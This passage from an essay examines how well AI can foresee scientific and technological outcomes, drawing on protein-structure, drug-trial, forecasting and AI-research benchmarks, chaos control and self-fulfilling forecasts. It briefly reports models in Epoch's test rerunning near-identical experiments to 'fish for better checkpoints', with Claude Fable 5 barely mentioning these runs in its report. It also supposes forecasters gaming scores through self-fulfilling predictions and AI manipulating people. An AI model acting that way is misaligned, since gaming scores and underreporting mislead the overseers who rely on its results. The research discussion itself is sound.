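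Later studies have found errors in AlphaFold's predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues reported in 2023 that its predicted protein shapes typically differed from the measured ones by 1.0 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter), while two measurements of the same protein in different crystals differed by 0.6. They recommend treating a prediction as a hypothesis. Some proteins can switch between two shapes, and Chakravarty and colleagues found in 2024 that AlphaFold predicted both shapes for only one of seven such proteins outside its training data.

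Masters and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer programs, including AlphaFold 3, have learned why a small molecule sticks to a protein. They took a protein that holds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and replaced the amino acids that grip it. Even when bulky replacements filled the space, the programs mostly placed ATP in its original position. The programs had learned where ATP usually sits without learning the physics that keeps it there. This matters for foresight because a new drug or material may be unlike anything in the archive of known structures.

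### Drugs

A drug has to work in a whole person, and scientists understand the human body much less well than they understand single molecules. The first two rates in the table come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which counted trial results up to the end of 2023 for drugs designed with AI.

| Trial phase | Main question | AI-designed drugs that succeeded | Usual success rate |
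|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is it safe enough to continue? | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40% to 65% |
| II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 4 of 10 (40%) | About 30% to 40% |
| III | Does it work in a large trial? | Too few results for a rate | About 60% |

The pattern makes sense given how much data AI has to learn from for each phase. Success in phase I depends largely on chemistry, such as whether the molecule is poisonous and how long it stays in the body, and chemists have tested huge numbers of molecules for these properties. In phase II, a well-made drug can still fail because it acts on something that doesn't cause the disease, and AI has far fewer examples from which to learn what does.

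With only 4 successes out of 10 in phase II, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI might already do much better than usual at this stage, or worse. Phase I results also depend on business decisions, because a company can stop developing a safe drug when it runs out of money. If the phase I and phase II success rates hold and the phase III rate stays at its past level, Jayatunga and colleagues expect 9% to 18% of the drugs that enter trials to reach patients, compared with 5% to 10% in the past.

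Two later results fit the same explanation. In December 2025 the company Takeda reported success in phase III for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose designers relied heavily on computer simulations of molecules. Its target was already well known, since an approved drug acts on the same protein. Rentosertib, from Insilico, is a harder test because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. In a phase II trial of 71 patients with a scarring lung disease, those on the highest dose gained 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but only 18 patients took the highest dose. Insilico says it went from the start of the project to a drug candidate in 18 months, and it published the phase II results more than four years after that.

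### Predicting what a study will find

A more direct test is to describe a study and ask for its result. Luo and colleagues did this for neuroscience in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They took summaries of recent papers and wrote a second version of each with a different but believable result. Language models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing.

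The test is easier than real foresight because somebody else has already chosen the question, designed the study and narrowed the outcome to two possibilities. Wu's tests, in which models could recognize scientific breakthroughs but not forecast them, suggest that this help matters. If errors are independent from one result to the next, the models will get five in a row right about 35% of the time and the neuroscientists about 10%. A laboratory that runs the first experiment before planning the second will do better than either.

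In social science, GPT-4's forecasts of how well different messages would work had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects in the study by Hewitt and colleagues. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 119 experts on an experiment about emotions, gender and how people judge one another. The experts' combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, and GPT-4's had one of 0.89. The older GPT-3.5 managed only 0.07. GPT-4 therefore predicted the results far better than GPT-3.5 and roughly as well as a large group of experts, but one experiment can't show whether that is the limit.

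Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models and experts pairs of machine learning research ideas and asked which had worked better in tests. On ideas about language processing, the system they trained for the task was right 64% of the time, while the 25 experts were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Across all subjects the system was right 77% of the time, but only 64% on unpublished ideas. Leading general models of the time did no better than chance, even when they could look up papers.

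In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set a harder task and also estimated how much of the error is irreducible. They asked models to predict the exact scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments from a description of each experiment and the earlier results in the same project. They divided each error by how much scores in that project usually changed from one experiment to the next. For example, an error of 1 point where scores usually change by 2 gives a scaled error of 0.5.

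Always predicting the previous score gives an average error of 0.61. To find out how much of this error is chance, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers that training uses. Even someone who knew the true average result of each experiment would have an error of about 0.21. The best models have closed half the gap between those two figures, with an error of roughly 0.41. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

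This is much better evidence of how much predictions could improve than most forecasting contests, because researchers can repeat a computer experiment but not an election. It shows that about half of the error that models could remove remains. The true share may be smaller, since the 0.21 leaves out some sources of chance, such as two programmers carrying out the same instructions differently. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't ask people to make the same predictions, so we don't know how the models compare with people.

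### Choosing what to study

Researchers also have to foresee which projects are worth starting, a skill they often call research taste. Baig, Joren and Benton published a test of it called *TASTE* in August 2026. It has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the task is to predict which proposal in each pair experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November. Two scored close to 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

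Even the 60% is weak evidence of any skill. Someone choosing by coin toss would score at least that high on 92 pairs about one time in 26, and 60% was the highest score among several models. The November result is still surprising, because models had become better at almost everything else in the meantime.

However, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, *TASTE* compares models with what experts prefer, not with how the projects turn out. If the experts picked the more successful proposal 65% of the time, a superintelligence that always picked it would agree with them only 65% of the time and would seem to have worse taste than a person. The scores show that models and experts judge proposals differently, but not which of them judges better.

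Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing foresight in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did much worse on concrete methods. One would expect this if directions continue existing trends while methods depend on ideas and results that don't exist yet. Matching published research also doesn't show that the models were right, because a whole field can follow an unproductive fashion.

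Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest AI models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### An attempt to rediscover a method

None of these tests required AI to make a discovery itself. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether it could (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group chose a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen the technique to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access.

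GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if one ignores how much it slowed training. The model seems to have done this by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, according to Owen and Bye. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical experiments until one scored well by luck. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but hardly mentioned them in its report.

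The comparison is more biased against AI than it looks, because Epoch chose a method that had worked. Many human researchers looking for better training methods that year presumably found nothing as good. If one team in twenty succeeds, a model as able as a typical team would also fail nineteen times out of twenty. A fair comparison would give several human teams the same task and the same 3,000 hours. The test also covered only one invention, so it can't show how often AI would fail.

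An earlier benchmark, *ResearchGym* (2026), supports the same conclusion and covers more than one task. It gives an agent the data and older methods from recent prize-level papers but withholds each paper's main idea. The agent beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs.

### Was it judgment or experiments?

If these models failed because they couldn't run enough experiments, a superintelligence in their place might have failed too. But if they chose or interpreted their experiments badly, a superintelligence could have done more with the same budget.

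Much of the evidence suggests that AI agents are limited by their judgment. Fable 5 and Sol spent computing time on repeated runs that they had identified as uninformative. In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave two agents research questions that human authors had already worked on but not published. According to SingularityHub, each agent had six days and $3,000 for the use of AI models, plus a budget for running experiments. Neither spent even half of the $3,000, and one stopped with 110 of its 144 hours left, so more money or time wouldn't have helped. The human authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

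Epoch also repeated its test with newer models whose training data probably included the human method, but neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as having one. A written method leaves out many small choices, and researchers often have to find good ones by trying them.

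Jaffe and Sherburn measured judgment separately from coding. In their eight tasks, the model under test decides which experiments to run and what the results mean, while a second model writes all the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with about 43% of the computing time, although the uncertainty is large (95% interval of 23% to 87%). On this evidence, AI already chooses some kinds of experiment better than good human researchers do.

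They also tested whether more thought could replace some of the experiments. One version of the older Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while each experiment ran. It wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what result would make it stop. It needed about 28% less computing time to make the same progress, but the estimate is so uncertain that it may have saved none. Even if the estimate is right, the model still had to run nearly three quarters of the experiments, measured in computing time.

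This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch's, because the two tests reward different things. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks have a clear score and quick feedback, and a researcher can do well by combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in 540 of the models' official solutions or in the human solutions, so the tasks can't show whether people are better at inventing methods. When they hid the scoring rule in four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, which suggests that much of the models' advantage depends on checking their progress.

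Research as a whole can also speed up before AI can do all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an assessment by the research group METR that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. METR thought most of the increase was probably due to AI's help with research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop this from continuing.

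Kirgis and Kapoor think a bottleneck is possible. Their post for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI does half of the work 100 times as fast, research as a whole only doubles in speed. If it does 90% of the work that fast, research becomes about 9 times as fast. A doubling could therefore mean that AI has taken over half of the work and cannot take over the rest, or that it is helping a little with everything and still improving, and METR's figure is consistent with both.

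### Where the cases disagree

The cases support, up to a point, the idea that reasoning achieves less the more a field depends on the outside world. AI can settle a mathematical question completely and predict most protein shapes well. It can make drugs that are safer than usual, but so far it does little better than usual at making drugs that work.

Research on AI is an exception to this ordering. It should come second, after mathematics, because it takes place entirely inside computers and an experiment may need only a few hours. But Epoch's models failed in AI research, while AlphaFold succeeded with real molecules.

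Two other differences between the fields, the number of solved examples and how reliably answers can be checked, explain this better. AlphaFold had 170,000 measured protein shapes to learn from, but there are few records of how people invented successful training methods or why drugs failed to help. Lean rejects every faulty proof, so 10,000 agents can try anything and keep only what works. But a score that varies by luck rewards the agent that tries most often, and Epoch's models exploited this.

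Many questions about new technology offer few past examples to learn from, and the answers come slowly. Only a few inventions have changed how a whole society lives, and the results took decades to appear. It is often easier to check whether a device can work, since an engineer can sometimes test a design against known physics in a day. But all of these cases involve AI that learns mostly from large numbers of examples. Anfinsen's experiments suggest that a protein's shape can in principle be calculated from physics, and a superintelligence that could do this would need far fewer examples. Nobody has built a system that can do it well enough to test this idea.

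## Whether an agent that can act needs to predict

A superintelligence with money, laboratories or influence could affect the events it predicts, unlike people in a forecasting contest. Some people therefore think its foresight matters less than it seems. It could choose plans that work in many possible futures, avoid situations it can't predict, or build the technology it wants instead of waiting to see whether somebody else does.

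The idea is about as old as computer weather forecasting. Around 1950, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard the mathematician John von Neumann speak about the weather. According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, Dyson summarized von Neumann's hopes this way: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control."

### Pinball and chess

Heninger calculated that nobody could predict a pinball's path among the bumpers for more than about 12 bounces, and also describes how professionals play. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers. Each catch removes the errors from the last shot, so a player only has to predict one shot at a time.

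Heninger still concludes that chaos puts a ceiling on a player's ability, but that ceiling applies only to players who have to send the ball among the bumpers. Chaos doesn't limit the score of a player who never misses the ramp. This strategy requires a predictable route to the points, which isn't always available. Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and Heninger guesses that designers do this to bring back the chaos. Similarly, a company that wants to cure a disease has to deal with the patients' biology, even if it is hard to predict.

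*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. An ordinary player can't predict Stockfish's moves, because she would have to play as well as it does, but she can easily predict that it will beat her. The supplement claims that, in the real world too, a smarter AI's actions are harder to predict, but its success in reaching its goal is easier to predict. If a superintelligence set out to build a cheap fusion reactor, people might reasonably expect it to succeed even if they couldn't guess the design.

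Chess suits this argument because it involves no luck and both players can see the whole board. In backgammon, which uses dice, even the best player in the world often loses a game to a good amateur. Stockfish also predicts a great deal, since it may examine millions of positions before a single move. But it doesn't need to predict where its pieces will be in thirty moves, because it can search again after each reply. Repeated short-range prediction replaces much of the long-range prediction it would otherwise need.

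### Keeping options open

An agent can also choose plans that depend less on forecasts. Suppose two kinds of battery are competing, and each has a 50% chance of winning the market. A factory that can make only one kind earns $100 million if that kind wins and loses $60 million if it doesn't, for an average of $20 million. A factory that can make either kind earns $70 million whichever kind wins. Knowing the winner in advance would be worth $80 million to a company that could build only specialized factories, but $30 million to one that could also build the flexible factory.

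Millner and Heyen's *Prediction* (2021) models a decision-maker who keeps receiving new forecasts and can adjust her plans at a cost. In this model, short-run forecasts can be much more important than long-run ones, even if adjusting is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. Barak and Edelman's doubts about AI's advantage at long-range planning therefore matter less for plans that an agent can keep revising.

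But some decisions can't be revised. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops mid-season. Owners of nuclear power plants have the same problem, because they spend most of the money before the plants produce any electricity.

### Controlling a chaotic system

Small, repeated corrections can work even in a chaotic system. Such a system passes close to many repeating patterns but never settles into one, because the patterns are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to hold a system in one of these patterns:

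1. Watch the system and find some of the repeating patterns that it passes near.
2. Choose the most useful pattern. Measure how quickly the system moves away from it, and how the system responds to a small change in one setting, such as a voltage.
3. Wait until the system happens to come close to that pattern.
4. Adjust the setting slightly to push the system back towards the pattern, then measure again and repeat.

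The controller doesn't have to be given the system's equations, because it can estimate what it needs from measurements. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method on a metal ribbon that swayed chaotically in a magnetic field, and switched it between two patterns at will.

Guinn's one-line equation, with 2 as the constant, shows how the corrections work. Each new x is the previous x squared, minus 2. If x is exactly −1 it stays there, since (−1)² − 2 = −1, but any small error doubles at each step. From −0.99, x goes to −1.02, then to −0.96. Now suppose an agent can change the constant slightly before each step. When x is −0.99, the agent subtracts 1.9801 instead of 2, and the next x is exactly −1. The general rule is

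change in the constant ≈ −2 × (x + 1)

If the agent can change the constant by at most 0.02, it has to wait until x comes within 0.01 of −1, which takes about 540 steps on average. After that, it can keep x there indefinitely.

Suppose the agent can measure x only to within 0.001. Someone who only watched x with the same instrument would lose track of it after about ten steps, because an error of 0.001 doubled ten times is about 1. The agent can keep x within about 0.002 of −1 by correcting it at every step, so it can predict x at step one million, 100,000 times as far ahead as the observer can.

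### What control requires

The agent has to keep measuring. In *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization*, Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004) proved that a controller can keep a system within bounds only if it receives information at least as fast as the system generates it. In the example, errors double at each step, so the agent needs at least 1 bit per step (log₂ 2). A pinball's errors grow fivefold with each bounce, so someone who could nudge the ball at every bounce would need at least about 2.3 bits per bounce (log₂ 5). Predicting 12 bounces ahead takes about 28 extra bits of precision in a single measurement, whereas a controller can collect those bits a few at a time.

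Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, found a similar limit for systems subject to random disturbances. Controlling such a system more tightly takes more information. By their formula, keeping a randomly flipping switch in the right position 99% of the time takes at least 13 times as much information as keeping it there 70% of the time.

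Control also requires a good model and continued access to the system, as a test on a simulated storm shows. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) let a controller intervene every hour for three days. Each time, it measured the storm, ran 100 one-hour forecasts and removed some water vapor from the air just above the sea, mostly about 250 kilometers from the storm's center. The storm weakened, although the controller never forecast more than an hour ahead. It might need to treat less than 1,000 square kilometers at a time, compared with about 100,000 for an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. The interventions stopped working when the researchers restricted them to the very smallest areas.

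This controller had advantages that a real one would lack. The same program produced both the storm and the forecasts, so the controller's model of the weather was perfect, and it had accurate measurements every ten kilometers. A real controller would also need a way to cut evaporation from a moving area of sea by 25% to 50%, which Sawada and colleagues don't claim anyone could do yet.

An agent may not have to intervene constantly. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (2019) describes a controller that acts only shortly before a dangerous burst and otherwise leaves the chaotic flow alone, though it still has to detect that a burst is coming.

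### Losing contact and facing rivals

An agent keeps control only while it keeps making corrections. In the example, x is within 0.002 of −1 when the agent makes its last correction. The error then doubles at every step, and after nine steps the agent knows no more about x than anyone else.

A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* applied this to manipulation, suggesting that if an AI had to keep correcting someone's thoughts because human minds are chaotic, a nature retreat might free the person from its influence. But many beliefs and habits last for years without correction, so a retreat would work only against influence that needs constant attention. An agent can also leave behind something that keeps making corrections, as a founder does when she retires and her staff still pursue her aims.

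Others acting on the same system can cancel the agent's push. Suppose a rival changes the constant in the example by slightly more than 0.01 after each of the agent's corrections, in a direction chosen by coin toss. Eventually x will move too far from −1 for the agent to bring it back. The agent is nearly twice as strong as its rival, and may be far more intelligent, but it can't predict the coin. To be sure of controlling a system that doubles errors, an agent has to be at least twice as strong as whoever is disturbing it. A superintelligence might well be that much stronger than its rivals, but its intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee control.

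### Can an agent do without predictions?

A theorem from Google DeepMind suggests that an agent with many goals has to be able to predict what its actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work out such an agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose a machine has a fixed but unknown chance of working each time the agent presses a button. An experimenter tells the agent to press the button 100 times, and lets it choose in advance whether its goal is for the machine to work at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent agent will choose the likelier goal. By repeating this with numbers other than 30, the experimenter can find where the agent switches from one goal to the other, which reveals the machine's chance of working.

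The longer the tasks an agent can handle, the more accurate its hidden predictions must be. If an outcome's true chance is 50% and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, its prediction will be off by at most 24 percentage points for goals with 11 steps and 7 for goals with 101. But an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need these predictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and that sometimes choose at random.

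The theorem doesn't require agents to make accurate long-range forecasts. It concerns the probabilities of what happens next, so an agent that knows a coin is fair satisfies it without being able to predict any toss. It also assumes that these probabilities never change, which isn't true of a world where new technologies keep appearing. And an agent with a narrow goal can ignore most of its surroundings. Where nobody can learn in advance how things work, Richens and colleagues expect that an agent will have to learn by acting, no faster than the world responds. A superintelligence that acts would then face the same delays as one that runs experiments.

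### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast is also an action, and it can change what happens. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, was annoyed enough to think about the problem, and soon had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit these gases, and much of the feared damage never happened.

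A trusted forecaster can sometimes choose which forecast comes true. Suppose investors believe whatever she says about a new reactor. If she gives it less than a 50% chance of working by 2040, they stay away, and its real chance is 10%. If she gives it 50% or more, they pay for the research, and its real chance is 80%. Both 10% and 80% would be accurate forecasts. But her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 if she says 10% and 0.16 if she says 80%, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would say 10% and keep investors away. People who train an AI to forecast well, and then act on its forecasts, could unintentionally reward it for doing the same.

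Trading on a good forecast tends to reduce the profit left to make from it. The founder of one AI forecasting company said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The same rate of growth would have given him more than $100 billion after another seven months, but he didn't expect to repeat it. He said his system had already taken most of the easy money, and people with similar systems were competing for the rest.

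His profits came from the difference between his system's probabilities and the market's prices. If an event has a 60% chance and a contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents, a buyer gains 20 cents on average. But buying pushes up the price, and at 60 cents the average gain is zero. His system could still forecast as accurately as before. A company that foresees a new technology may likewise lose its commercial advantage when its rivals foresee it too, even though its forecast is no less accurate.

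### Several superintelligences

If there were several superintelligences, each would have to predict the others. Those with opposed interests might try to be unpredictable. Suppose two companies are each choosing between two equally attractive countries for a product launch. One wants to avoid its rival, while the rival wants to launch in the same country. Each company's safest strategy is to toss a coin. The other then can't expect a Brier score better than 0.25 when it predicts the choice, however intelligent it is. Superintelligences that wanted to cooperate, for example by agreeing on a common plug design, would gain from announcing their plans. If they could also prove that they would keep their promises, they might be easier to predict than people.

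They would probably make discoveries faster too. If research went ten times as fast, as Amodei expects in biology, a five-year forecast would have to cover fifty years of research at today's pace. Each superintelligence might therefore find it harder to predict a given number of years ahead than it would if it were the only one, unless they coordinated their plans or one became much stronger than the rest. Nobody has been able to test this. In markets, which are a rough comparison, competition between skilled traders makes prices more accurate. This gives everyone better forecasts but makes the prices harder for any one trader to beat.

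### Deciding instead of forecasting

An agent that sets the research agenda can forecast partly from its own decisions. This helps most with timing. Suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance of starting a project this year, and a 90% chance of finishing it by 2035 if it starts now but no chance otherwise. An outsider's best forecast is 45%, with an expected Brier score of about 0.25. The director who has just decided to start can forecast 90% and expect a score of 0.09. She needs no more forecasting skill than the outsider to do this, because the outsider has to guess what she decided.

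In 1961 President Kennedy, who could ask Congress for the money, proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Two Americans landed in 1969. In 1970 members of Congress called for the conquest of cancer by 1976. Engineers in 1961 knew the physics of spaceflight, but nobody in 1970 understood cancer well enough for a deadline and research money to produce a cure on time. A superintelligence could set the date of an invention most reliably if the remaining work was mostly engineering.

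An agent's decisions can't change whether physics allows a device. The agent can make this matter less by using only designs it is sure about, as exploratory engineers do. It can also test a design to find out whether it works. But if its goal requires an impossible device, its power to act won't help.

An agent that can act has less need to predict a technology's cost, because it has some control over that cost. The price of batteries depends largely on how many batteries people have already made, and an agent that owned the factories could decide how many more to make. It still couldn't choose how much the price would fall with each doubling of production. It has less control over adoption. It can lower the price or advertise, but buyers, regulators and rivals make their own decisions.

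Consequences are harder to control because they involve many people and sometimes appear very late. An agent can correct some harmful effects as it notices them, which reduces its need to foresee them. Correcting them later works badly when harm builds up slowly and is hard to undo. CFCs can stay in the air for decades, so even after governments limited them, the gases already released kept damaging the ozone layer.
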